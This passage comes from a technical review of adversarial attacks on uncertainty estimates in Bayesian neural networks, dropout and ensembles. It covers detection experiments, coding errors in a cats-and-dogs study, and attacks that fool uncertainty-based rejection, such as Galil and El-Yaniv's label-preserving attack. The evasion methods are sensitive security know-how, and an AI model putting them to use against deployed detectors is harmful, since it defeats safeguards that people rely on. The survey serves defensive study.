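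A rule that flagged unusually low entropy would fail against an attacker who knew about it. Entropy falls gradually from its peak as the attack moves an image past the decision boundary. If the network typically classifies clean photographs with 90% confidence, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.325 nats, the attacker can stop when the wrong class reaches 90%. This takes fewer steps than the original attack. A rule that flagged both unusually high and low entropy would fail in the same way.

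Schweighofer and colleagues tried the reversed rule on their PGD images and similarly objected that it relies on knowing in advance that the attack makes the network very confident. Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise the entropy of MNIST digits than to lower the entropy of unfamiliar letters, which suggests that an attacker could easily raise low entropy back to a normal level.

Whether attacked images have higher or lower entropy than clean ones also varies between networks. Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, used entropy to detect CIFAR-10 images attacked with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one. The AUROC was 0.14 for an ordinary network, 0.37 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.74 for SWAG, which samples weights from a Gaussian fitted to the weights reached during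 training. The attack reduced the accuracy of all three networks to below 2%. Flagging low entropy instead of high would have worked well on the ordinary network but badly on the SWAG network, even without an attacker trying to evade detection.

### Errors in the cats-and-dogs experiment

Feng and colleagues found three errors in Smith and Gal's code, one of which affected the noisy images. The code centred the pixel values by subtracting an average, so they ran from roughly −120 to 150, but after adding noise it clipped them to the range from 0 to 1. Nearly every value became exactly 0 or 1. The network's usual inputs have values more than a hundred times as large, so on that scale the clipped images were all close to the same uniform grey. The dropout samples therefore gave similar predictions for each image, and the mutual information was very low.

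Mutual information easily separated these images from attacks, although they were meant to be hard negatives that a detector might mistake for attacks. Suppose that there were equal numbers of clean and noisy images. The reported AUROC is then the average of the AUROC against clean images and the AUROC against noisy images. If every attacked image had higher mutual information than every noisy image, the AUROC against noisy images would be 1. An average of 0.73 would then mean an AUROC of only 0.46 against clean images, slightly worse than chance. The whole advantage of mutual information could thus have come from the faulty noisy images.

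Another error involved batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread. During training, the network computes the mean and spread from the current batch of images. At test time it should use fixed values, so that the prediction for one image does not depend on the others in its batch. Smith and Gal's code left the network in training mode and processed the clean, noisy and attacked images separately. Each image's uncertainty score could therefore depend on whether its batch was clean, noisy or attacked, information that would not be available to a detector in use.

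When Feng and colleagues fixed only the batch normalisation, the distortion from the noisy images grew. This may be because a network in training mode divides by the small spread of the clipped images, which restores some of their contrast.

The remaining error was the double softmax that Feng and colleagues also found in other attack code, but it probably had little effect here. In a two-class problem, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.73 and a probability of 0 into 0.27. The flattened probability still rises and falls with the original one, so its gradient points the same way. All three attacks depend only on the gradient's direction. If they followed a single averaged prediction, they would therefore take the same steps with or without the second softmax, apart from rounding errors. With more classes, the second softmax can also change the gradient's direction.

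Clipping cannot explain entropy's AUROC of 0.07, because the code did not clip the clean images. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, the AUROC against the clean images alone would be at most 0.14, even if attacked images had lower entropy than every noisy image. Either the batch statistics caused this reversal or the attack made the network unusually confident.

Feng and colleagues corrected the errors and repeated the test with a budget of 10/255. They plotted selective accuracy against the rejection rate for both predictive entropy and mutual information. A useful score would have produced a rising curve. With the ten-step attack that Smith and Gal had intended, the curves were essentially flat, and neither measure had an advantage. With 40 steps, the curves fell because the system rejected more clean images than attacked ones. Feng and colleagues also built a stronger attack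 that first fooled the network with dropout switched off and then lowered the uncertainty of the dropout version. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

Feng and colleagues note that these selective accuracies are not comparable with Smith and Gal's AUROCs, but the two metrics should still agree in direction. A flat curve means that rejected images were no more likely to be wrong than retained ones. The original iterative attack changed about 92% of the labels at this budget, so nearly all the attacked images would have been errors, and a flat curve would correspond to an AUROC near 0.5. The curves do not rule out a small difference between the measures.

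The correction removes the best-known evidence for mutual information, but it covers only one kind of Bayesian network. Smith and Gal applied dropout only at the input to the new final layer, so all 20 passes shared the same features and could show little of the disagreement that the off-manifold argument predicts. Networks whose samples differ in their early layers would test the argument more fairly.

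### Dropout variance at the boundary and beyond it

Feinman and colleagues tested more directly whether off-manifold images cause disagreement. They attacked networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 and measured the variance of the class probabilities over 50 passes. They compared each attacked image with its original, which controls for differences in how difficult the images are.

They ran the iterative attack in two versions. One stopped as soon as the network made an error, and the other continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the decision boundary. They also used FGSM and two attacks that alter a limited number of pixels. The saliency map attack repeatedly changes the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong class, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that produces an error by a chosen margin.

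A second measure estimates how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an image, using the values in the network's last hidden layer. A low density suggests that the image lies off the manifold. The table gives the percentage of images for which each measure moved in the expected direction.

| Attack | Variance rose, MNIST | Variance rose, CIFAR-10 | Density fell, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
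| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Iterative, stopped at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Iterative, continued | 60.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| Saliency map | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

When the iterative attack stopped at the first error, variance rose for 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. When the attack continued past that point, variance fell for almost all images and rose for only 4.0%. The three-sample example predicts this rise and fall.

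This is also strong evidence against the premise that posterior samples disagree off the manifold. The continued attack moved the CIFAR-10 images more than four times as far from the originals, with an average distance of 2.14 against 0.48. The density estimate fell for 98.8% of them, which suggests they lay further from the training data. The dropout samples still agreed more closely about them than about the originals.

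Comparisons between attacked and noisy images depend on the stopping point in the same way. Feinman and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each CIFAR-10 image, matching the overall size of the attack's perturbation. The attacked image had higher variance than the noisy one in 83.3% of cases when the attack stopped at the first error, and in 3.6% when it continued past that point.

Feinman and colleagues report much higher AUROCs (0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers) for a classifier that combines variance with density and was trained on images made with the same attacks. For the continued attack on CIFAR-10 the AUROC was 0.95, and density must have supplied nearly all of the detection. A detector using dropout variance alone would have tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones, even though the attacker had not tried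 to lower the variance.

### Attacks on speech recognition

Entropy was the best of four measures compared for detecting attacks on speech recognition. Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues built systems that recognise spoken sequences of digits (*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2020). At each time step, a small network assigns probabilities to 95 speech sounds or parts of sounds, and a separate decoder turns these into the most likely digit sequence. The attacker used PGD to make the system output a different, randomly chosen sequence.

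Däubener and colleagues tested an ordinary network, an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 samples, and a variational Bayesian network with five samples. They measured entropy, mutual information, variance, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between consecutive sampled predictions. They computed each AUROC from 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked recordings.

| Network and budget | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Sample variance | Average divergence |
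|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.05 | 0.989 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble, 0.05 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.455 | 0.892 |
| Dropout, 0.05 | 0.978 | 0.498 | 0.637 | 0.443 |
| Variational, 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.794 | 0.667 | 0.777 |
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 0.997 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble, 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.964 | 0.461 | 0.624 |
| Dropout, 0.02 | 0.991 | 0.411 | 0.937 | 0.578 |
| Variational, 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.462 | 0.489 | 0.448 |

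Predictive entropy never scored below 0.978. Mutual information matched it only for the ensemble and was at or below chance in three of the other four cases. The ordinary network's entropy worked as well as any of the Bayesian measures, so sampling weights did not improve detection.

Däubener and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the scores of clean recordings and flagged any recording whose score was improbable under it, whether unusually low or unusually high. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore means that attacked recordings tended to have more typical scores than clean ones. It does not show that their uncertainty was lower. This makes little difference for entropy, because attacked recordings clearly tended to have higher entropy.

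The contrast with images probably arises because an attacker has to control the network's output at many time steps to change a spoken sequence, whereas an image classifier produces only one output. Däubener and colleagues scored each recording by its highest entropy at any time step, so a single step near a decision boundary could reveal the attack. For every network, entropy detected the smaller perturbations slightly better than the larger ones. This fits the explanation, because a weaker attack should leave more steps close to a boundary.

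The attacks on the three sampling-based systems also only partly succeeded. Accuracy measured against the attacker's chosen sequence reached 0.4 to 0.7 at the larger budgets and was much higher for the ordinary network. Däubener and colleagues followed the gradient of only one weight sample at each step, because averaging over several weakened the attack. They suggest this is because the decoder favours consistency over time. The results may not carry over to larger vocabularies, which they did not test, or to attackers who also try to keep entropy low.

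### Mutual information with tuned sampling

Sheikholeslami and colleagues report the most favourable results for mutual information among those that Feng and colleagues did not re-examine. They expected their uncertainty-minimising detector to reduce uncertainty more for clean images than for attacked ones, and so cause fewer false alarms. They used mutual information as the score throughout and compared their sampling scheme with ordinary dropout, with 20 passes for each.

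On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 10/255, the AUROC of mutual information with ordinary dropout was 0.77 under FGSM, 0.70 under the iterative and momentum attacks, and 0.79 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper's own scheme raised the AUROC to 0.82 under FGSM, 0.74 under the momentum attack and 0.82 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but lowered it to 0.67 under the iterative attack. On photographs of cats and dogs, the AUROC under the momentum attack was 0.64 with ordinary dropout and 0.72 with the paper's scheme.

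These results are modestly but clearly better than chance, and clipped noisy images cannot explain them because the negatives were clean images. However, two features of the tests made detection easier. Sheikholeslami and colleagues used validation images to choose the dropout rate and the position of the dropout layers separately for each attack. When they fixed these settings and mixed all the attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.72 for ordinary dropout and 0.76 for their scheme. They also included only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which tends to remove the clean images with high uncertainty that are most likely to cause false alarms.

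The exclusion matters for the comparison with entropy, because mutual information is supposed to have its advantage on clean images that are hard to classify. Sheikholeslami and colleagues did not report results for entropy, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether mutual information did better.

Schweighofer and colleagues' PGD results also favour measures of disagreement, but the attack targeted a single ensemble member, which creates disagreement by construction. Given these results and those on speech, mutual information looks most promising when it is computed from an ensemble, but a test on images would have to attack the ensemble's averaged prediction.

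### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have mostly used clean, unfamiliar or otherwise altered inputs instead of adversarial attacks. Mutual information and variance usually rank such inputs similarly. Saran and colleagues compared mutual information with the standard deviation of the sampled probabilities in their DNA-binding networks. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 for Bayesian networks and ensembles, so the two scores agreed on at least 93% of pairs if there were no ties. Both scores also shifted in the same way when the researchers perturbed the inputs.

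*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The gap between the measures was largest for a deep ensemble, whose AUROC, averaged over four runs, was 0.658 with mutual information and 0.663 with standard deviation. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) also found that mutual information and the variance of the predicted class's probability performed similarly in practice.

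The agreement may not hold for strong attacks, because variance shrinks faster than mutual information when predictions become confident. In the speech experiment, the two measures had AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.411 for the same dropout network and attack.

Entropy tracked loss much more closely than variance did in *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026), which studies networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph. The rank correlation with each node's loss was 0.84 to 0.89 for entropy and 0.30 to 0.53 for dropout variance. The paper attributes this gap to variance peaking near a probability of one half, whereas the highest losses come from confident errors. That cannot explain the gap, because the entropy of a two-class prediction also peaks at one half.

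A more likely reason is that loss was the standard of comparison. For a correct two-class prediction with probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$. Loss and entropy both fall as $p$ rises, so they rank all the correct predictions identically. If most predictions are correct, the overall correlation will be high even if entropy identifies the errors badly. Variance does not have this advantage. A fairer comparison would use the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones, on both clean and attacked inputs.

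## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty measure itself

A label attack changes the uncertainty score only as a side effect. An attacker can also target the score directly. This often takes a smaller change to the input, because the predicted class can stay the same. The attacker may want wrong predictions to look certain, correct predictions to look doubtful, or unfamiliar inputs to look familiar.

### Objectives for each aim

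Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, express such attacks in one formula. For an uncertainty measure $U$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \gamma\,U(x+\delta),$$

with $\gamma = 1$ to lower the uncertainty and $\gamma = -1$ to raise it. $U$ can be the predictive entropy $H(\bar p)$, the mutual information $I$ or the summed variance $\sum_k V_k$.

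Lowering $U$ on a wrong answer gets it past the rejection threshold. Ledda and colleagues give the example of software that counts people in surveillance video, where falsely low uncertainty could lead police to trust an undercount in poor light. Raising $U$ on a right answer causes a needless rejection, so doctors might have to recheck scans that a network had read correctly. An attacker can also make an unfamiliar input look familiar by lowering $U$ on an image that belongs to none of the network's classes, in which case any answer the system accepts is wrong.

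An attacker who starts from a correctly classified image and wants a confident error must also change the label. PGD+ attacks the label first, then the entropy. Ledda and colleagues describe an attack by Grosse and colleagues (2018) that instead requires the wrong class to have a probability above 95% and the uncertainty to be no higher than for the original image.

The choice of uncertainty measure affects the predictions an attack produces. Suppose two posterior samples give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 on an unfamiliar image. The attacker can lower the uncertainty by making the samples agree or by making both confident.

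| Probabilities of the first class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 (before the attack) | 0.673 | 0.086 | 0.0400 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 (agreement) | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.97 (confidence) | 0.098 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

Agreement among predictions alone reduces mutual information and variance to zero but leaves predictive entropy unchanged. Confidence lowers all three measures, because a mean probability near one makes predictive entropy small and limits how large mutual information and variance can be.

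The gradients show which of these routes an attacker tends to follow. Let sample $t$ have probability $p_t$, log-odds $m_t$ and log-odds gradient $g_t$, and let $M$ be the log-odds of the mean probability $\bar p$. For two classes,

$$\nabla H(\bar p) = -\frac{M}{T}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,g_t ,$$

$$\nabla I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (m_t-M)\,p_t(1-p_t)\,g_t ,$$

$$\nabla V = \frac{2}{T}\sum_t (p_t-\bar p)\,p_t(1-p_t)\,g_t .$$

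The gradient of predictive entropy is a multiple of the gradient of $\bar p$, so an attacker who follows it moves the mean prediction. The gradients of mutual information and variance weight samples above and below the mean with opposite signs. If the factors $p_t(1-p_t)$ are similar, the samples' shared movement largely cancels, and the attacker follows the differences between the samples.

Ledda and colleagues propose two attacks on networks that sample their predictions. Their minimum variance attack directly lowers the summed variance. Their stabilising attack raises the mean probability of the class that is already most likely, which eventually lowers entropy, mutual information and variance.

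### An attack that keeps every label

Galil and El-Yaniv designed their attack on confidence estimation to damage selective prediction without changing the network's accuracy. It uses a confidence score $\kappa$, such as the softmax probability of the predicted class, and takes one step:

$$\tilde x = \begin{cases} x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa) & \text{if the prediction is right,}\\ x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

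If the step changes the predicted label, the attacker halves the step and tries again, for up to 15 attempts. If every attempt changes the label, the attacker leaves the image unchanged. Correctly classified images move towards the decision boundary without crossing it, while misclassified images move away from it. The attacker needs the true label to know which direction to move each image.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. After an attack with a budget of 0.005, EfficientNetB0, a network with 77.7% accuracy, was wrong about almost all of the 20% of images on which it was most confident. In one example, the attack made the network more confident that an image of binoculars showed a tank than that an image of a tank did.

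The AURC rose from 0.069 to 0.553. To judge how bad that is, one can work out the AURC for a network with a fixed error rate $e$ under three orderings of its answers:

| Ordering | AURC | EfficientNetB0 ($e$ = 0.223) |
|---|---|---|
| All right answers ranked as more certain | $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$ | 0.027 |
| Random | $e$ | 0.223 |
| All wrong answers ranked as more certain | $e\,(1-\ln e)$ | 0.558 |

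The attack came within 0.005 of a complete inversion, while the accuracy stayed at 77.7%.

A budget of 0.005 is only slightly more than one brightness level of an 8-bit image, and some of the tests used a tenth of that or less. Changes that small require feeding numbers straight into the network, because saving the input as an 8-bit image file rounds away any change smaller than about 0.002. The results for the smallest budgets therefore show how sensitive the scores are, but they apply to fewer real attackers.

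### Dropout entropy and dropout variance

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked Monte Carlo dropout, with either predictive entropy or sample variance as the uncertainty score. In the direct version, the attacker follows the gradient of that score. In the indirect version, the attacker switches dropout off and follows the gradient of the resulting single network's softmax probability. The table gives AURC times 1,000 for MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, with 10 dropout passes and a perturbation budget of 0.005.

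| Uncertainty score | No attack | Indirect attack (softmax) | Direct attack (the score itself) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 95 | 626 | 588 |
| Sample variance | 120 | 624 | 453 |

The network's accuracy is about 71.7%, so rejecting predictions at random would give 283, and ranking every wrong prediction as more certain than every correct one would give about 640. The indirect attack nearly inverted the rankings from both scores. Variance was worse than the other score at finding errors on clean images, and it was no better under the stronger attack.

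Attacking the softmax probability does more damage than attacking the uncertainty score itself. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the softmax probability lets the attacker change the distance to the decision boundary more directly. When the score is variance, the gradients above suggest a further reason. A direct attack mostly follows the differences between particular dropout passes, but the network draws new passes when it scores the altered image, so some of those differences will have changed. The softmax attack follows a direction that most passes share. It makes wrong predictions more confident, which lowers their variance, and moves correct predictions towards the boundary, where the same disagreement between passes produces more variance.

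The rule about keeping labels also limits the direct attack. Lowering the variance between passes can make them agree on a different class, whereas raising the probability of the predicted class, as the indirect attack does, rarely changes the label. The average final step was 0.00148 for the direct attack on variance and 0.00194 for the indirect one. Average log loss rose from 1.15 to 2.07 under the direct attack and to 3.77 under the indirect one, so the direct attack changed the probabilities much less.

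The system uses the same score in both tests, so an attacker can choose the indirect attack, which gives 624. The lower figure for the direct attack on variance, 453, is therefore no evidence of robustness, and even 453 is much worse than random rejection. Raising the budget to 0.05 lowered the damage from the indirect attack to 445 because a single long step overshoots, but an attacker with that budget could still take the shorter step. Galil and El-Yaniv expect that a version with many small steps would do more harm.

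The indirect attack, through softmax, is usually stronger than the direct one, but not always. For VGG16, an older and larger network, attacks on predictive entropy with 10 passes gave 408 indirectly and 521 directly. With 30 passes, the indirect attack was stronger, at 503 against 434. It was also clearly stronger on variance, at 566 against 415. SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which inputs to reject, was also more vulnerable to the indirect attack. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the answers it retained rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when the attacker targeted that output and to 8.29% when the attacker targeted softmax.

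### Ensembles of different sizes

The same attack on deep ensembles of ResNet-50s shows how much protection extra members provide. The attacker had full access to every member, and the uncertainty score was computed from the averaged softmax probability. All figures are AURC times 1,000.

| Members | No attack | Budget 0.00005 | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Random rejection | Complete inversion |
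|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 86 | 269 | 555 | 240 | 582 |
| 3 | 65 | 74 | 177 | 533 | 228 | 565 |
| 5 | 64 | 71 | 155 | 523 | 224 | 559 |
| 10 | 63 | 69 | 134 | 511 | 222 | 556 |

Larger ensembles resisted the attack better at every budget. The difference mattered most at 0.0005, where the single network's ranking was worse than random but the ten-member ensemble still rejected errors fairly well. At 0.005 the ensembles failed almost as badly as the single network. Averaging more networks thus forces the attacker to use a somewhat larger perturbation, though still a tiny one. Galil and El-Yaniv did not compute mutual information or variance for the ensembles, so the experiment does not test whether the members' disagreement would have been a better score than their average.

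### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

A system that rejects unfamiliar images relies on those images having high uncertainty. Feng and colleagues tested this on sets with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. They altered only the unfamiliar images, using FGSM or 40-step PGD to lower predictive entropy. The unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing for the MNIST networks and handwritten digits for the FashionMNIST networks. The table gives ASA in percent.

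| Inference method | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: FGSM | MNIST: PGD | FashionMNIST: no attack | FashionMNIST: FGSM | FashionMNIST: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
| Dropout | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 | 77.1 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| Mean-field variational | 83.9 | 48.2 | 18.0 | 75.3 | 46.5 | 16.8 |
| Function-space variational | 84.1 | 60.0 | 15.5 | 76.8 | 28.9 | 15.2 |

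Without an attack, the MNIST networks were close to the ceiling of 84.7%. PGD reduced function-space inference to the floor, meaning the network had lower entropy on nearly every attacked picture of clothing than on the digits. HMC fell to 47.2%, slightly below the 49.6% expected from random rejection. The attack had made its entropy useless for choosing which inputs to reject, but had not inverted it. Gaussian noise of the same size per pixel left all the scores almost unchanged.

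Feng and colleagues say that FGSM was too weak to reverse the ranking. That is true for CIFAR-10, where the ASA stayed between 73% and 78% under FGSM and only PGD reduced it to its minimum. It is not true for FashionMNIST, where function-space inference scored 28.9% under FGSM, below the roughly 46% expected from random rejection.

### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

Arce and colleagues attacked predictive entropy in both directions. They trained a small Bayesian neural network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, on MNIST digits. For unfamiliar images they used notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in many typefaces. They tried to raise the entropy on the digits and lower it on the letters until entropy no longer separated the two groups.

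Their point attack moves an average over the predictive distribution towards a chosen value. To raise entropy, the attacker minimises the squared distance between the mean prediction and the uniform distribution, in which each of the $K$ classes has probability $1/K$. Their distribution attack chooses a complete target distribution $\pi_A$ and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the network's prediction. For a uniform target, the divergence is

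$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_A\,\|\,\bar p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \bar p_k .$$

For a target that gives all the probability to one class $c$, it is $-\log \bar p_c$, the ordinary loss with $c$ as the label.

The distribution attack raised the entropy of digits more than the other attack did, and the two lowered the entropy of letters about equally. Arce and colleagues limited the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. With a limit of 0.5, the attacks nearly removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters. If the attacker spread that length evenly over a 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, each pixel would change by only 0.018, whereas Feng and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3.

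With both attacks, raising entropy was easier than lowering it. One likely reason is that low entropy requires every posterior sample to confidently predict the same class, whereas an attacker can raise entropy by changing only some of the samples. If ten samples all confidently classify a digit as a 7, making five of them confidently predict a 1 raises the entropy from near zero to 0.69 nats. If the ten samples are split between several classes on a letter, the attacker has to make them all agree to bring the entropy near zero. Feng and colleagues had little trouble lowering entropy, but their much larger budget may explain that. Arce and colleagues also used a very small network, so the asymmetry may not hold for larger ones.

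For a classifier, the full predictive distribution is the mean prediction $\bar p$, so this attack does not control disagreement. The raised entropy may therefore come with high or low mutual information. Arce and colleagues measured only the entropy, so their results do not show whether a system using mutual information would have flagged an attacked digit as uncertain.

### Raising epistemic uncertainty in a regression

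Arce and colleagues also ran a simple regression experiment in which the epistemic part has an exact formula. The model predicts a number from two inputs, with known noise variance $\sigma^2$, and its predictive variance at input $x$ is

$$x^\top \Lambda^{-1}x + \sigma^2 .$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ grows with the training data, so the first term is epistemic. The second term is aleatoric and does not depend on $x$, so the attacker can change only the first. Arce and colleagues tried to quadruple the total variance without changing the mean.

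The attack failed when the training set was large. The inputs and the noise both had a standard deviation of 1, so with 700 training points $\Lambda$ is close to 701 times the identity matrix, and the attacker would have to move the input about 46 units from the centre of the data to quadruple the variance. With only 10 training points, about 6 units would be enough. Most of the attacks in that setting moved inputs away from the training data and raised the variance, though one with a budget of 1 still fell short of its target. In this model, an attacker cannot produce much epistemic uncertainty without moving the input far from the data.

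An attacker has more opportunities with image classifiers, because a small perturbation towards a decision boundary can raise variance and mutual information even when the perturbed image is still close to a training image.

### Using variance to cause errors

An attacker can also raise the uncertainty to change the predicted label. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, replaced the loss in iterated attacks with the sample variance of 50 dropout passes. Variance is high near the decision boundary, so moving an input towards higher variance often takes it across the boundary. The attacker does not need the true label. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images for which each attack changed the prediction.

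| Objective | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss | 82.6% | 82.9% | 88.1% |
| Raise the variance | 75.7% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Raise the variance, then lower it after the label changes | 65.1% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| Raise both the loss and the variance | 85.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The combined attack that Tuna and colleagues tested adds a full step for loss and another for variance, so any pixel on which the two gradients have the same sign moves twice as far per step as in either attack alone. The signs matched for 693 and 639 of the 784 pixels in the two MNIST images they analysed. On another image, the separate attacks changed the label at the fourth step and the combined attack at the second, as one would expect from doubling the step. Tuna and colleagues conclude that loss and variance compensate for each other's weaknesses, but a fair comparison would give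 the loss attack the same step size as the combined attack.

Only the attack that lowers the variance again is designed to produce a confident error, and it failed most often. Tuna and colleagues explain that the variance can peak beyond the decision boundary, so an attacker who starts lowering it between the boundary and the peak moves the input back to its original class.

The earlier example of three posterior samples shows the same thing. The label changes at a distance of 2, but variance peaks at about 2.5 and mutual information at about 2.8. An attacker who began to lower either measure at 2.2 would move the input back across the boundary and undo the attack. Predictive entropy peaks at the boundary, so lowering it from 2.2 moves the input further into the wrong class. Entropy is therefore the easier second-stage target for an attacker who wants a confident error, even if the detector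 uses variance or mutual information.

An attacker can also get past the peak by optimizing harder for the wrong label. Ledda and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated a detector based on dropout variance 98% of the time on CIFAR-10, though the attack needed a notably large perturbation. The detector had caught 96% of earlier attacks, with false alarms on 1% of clean images.

### Mutual information as the target

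No published attack from 2025 or 2026 seems to use mutual information as its objective. Arce and colleagues target the mean prediction, and *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests defences against an attack on entropy. The lack of a dedicated attack is not a reason to trust mutual information, because an attacker can lower it without computing its gradient. The stabilising attack does this by raising the probability of one class until the ceiling on mutual information takes effect.

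When the answer is correct, mutual information is harder to raise indirectly than entropy. Moving the mean prediction to the boundary always raises entropy, but it raises mutual information only if the samples disagree. An attack that targets mutual information directly would have to find a direction in which the samples' gradients differ.

Such a direct attack should work better on a deep ensemble than on Monte Carlo dropout. An ensemble uses the same networks for every prediction, so the attacker can learn how they differ and make them disagree, whereas dropout samples new networks each time. Galil and El-Yaniv's direct attack on dropout variance was weak, which is consistent with this, but nobody has compared attacks on the two kinds of model with mutual information as the objective.

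### How much the attacker must know

The attacks differ in how much access to the network they require and in whether the attacker must know the right answer.

| Attack | Access to the network | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Galil and El-Yaniv, strongest version | Full | Needed |
| Galil and El-Yaniv, weaker version | Predicted labels only, plus substitute networks | Needed |
| Feng and colleagues, unfamiliar images | Full, including posterior samples | Not needed |
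| Ledda and colleagues, stabilising attack | Full | Not needed |
| Arce and colleagues, entropy attacks | Full | Not needed |
| Tuna and colleagues, raising the variance | Full | Not needed |

The attack that Feng and colleagues describe requires little knowledge beyond the network, because anyone who submits an unfamiliar image usually knows that it is unfamiliar. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack uses true labels, which they acknowledge are harder to get for a large number of images. They suggest that an attacker could instead use another accurate model's predictions, or favour one label regardless of whether it is correct. For example, a fraudster who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the network's confidence whenever its output was to approve a loan.

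In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of vulnerability that does not depend on labels. This measure, the uncertainty span, is the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty that an attacker can reach for a given input within the perturbation budget. A wide span leaves room for any of the attacks, because each only requires reaching a value within it.

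The span also captures damage that AURC misses. If an attacker without labels lowered every input's uncertainty by the same amount, the ranking and the AURC would stay the same, but a system with a fixed threshold would begin to accept answers that it should reject. Raising every score would send too many answers to human reviewers. Either attack could be noticed through a sudden change in the rejection rate, and so could the attack of Galil and El-Yaniv, which makes the model less certain of most of its right answers. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice could change the uncertainty of only the wrong answers.

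Without access to the network, attacks on uncertainty are weaker but still harmful. Galil and El-Yaniv computed perturbations on ten substitute ResNet-50s and applied them to other networks. For MobileNetV2 with 30 dropout passes and a perturbation budget of 0.005, AURC times 1,000 rose from 95 to 213, compared with 623 under full access. With a budget ten times larger, it reached 275, about the level of random rejection. The attack was stronger when the substitutes resembled the target. Against an ensemble of five ResNet-50s, with a budget of 0.005, substitutes of the same design gave 279, which is worse than random rejection, and substitutes of other designs gave 182.

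Attackers with partial knowledge had mixed success in the regression tests by Arce and colleagues. One attack falsified a wine's measured properties to raise a Bayesian network's estimate of its value from about 1.4 to 3. Not knowing the network's architecture hardly mattered. An attacker with a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73, and one with only the seven least informative of the eleven properties missed it by 1.36. Arce and colleagues call the last attack reasonably effective, but it only reduced the gap from about 1.6 to 1.36.

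Attacks on uncertainty depended more on knowing the training data than attacks on the predicted mean did. In the two-input regression, an attacker with a different training set and a different prior found no perturbation of any size that raised the predictive variance as intended, although a similar attacker could still shift the predicted mean. This is probably because an attacker can learn the relationship that determines the mean from any sample of the data, but needs the particular training set to know where its gaps make the epistemic variance high.

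## Whether a better posterior protects the measures

Dropout and mean-field variational inference only roughly approximate the posterior, so the failures under attack may come from the approximation rather than the measures. If samples from the true posterior disagreed more on inputs away from the training data, an attacker would find it harder to make them all confident in the same wrong class. Two theorems support this idea for idealised networks, but experiments on real networks give it much weaker support.

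### Networks that make no confident errors

Gal and Smith, who also ran the cats-and-dogs experiment, prove in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a Bayesian network with two properties has no adversarial examples. They define an adversarial example as either an input far from the training data that gets a high class probability, or a perturbed input whose confident prediction differs from the confident prediction on the original. An attack that leaves the network wrong but unsure does not count, so the theorem is about whether the network is uncertain when it is wrong.

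The first property is that the architecture is invariant to every change that preserves the label of real data. If shifting a digit by two pixels never changes its class, the shift must not change the prediction either. Each training image then represents all its variants, and the network can be confident about new images of the same kind. The second property is that mutual information is high everywhere except close to the training images and their variants.

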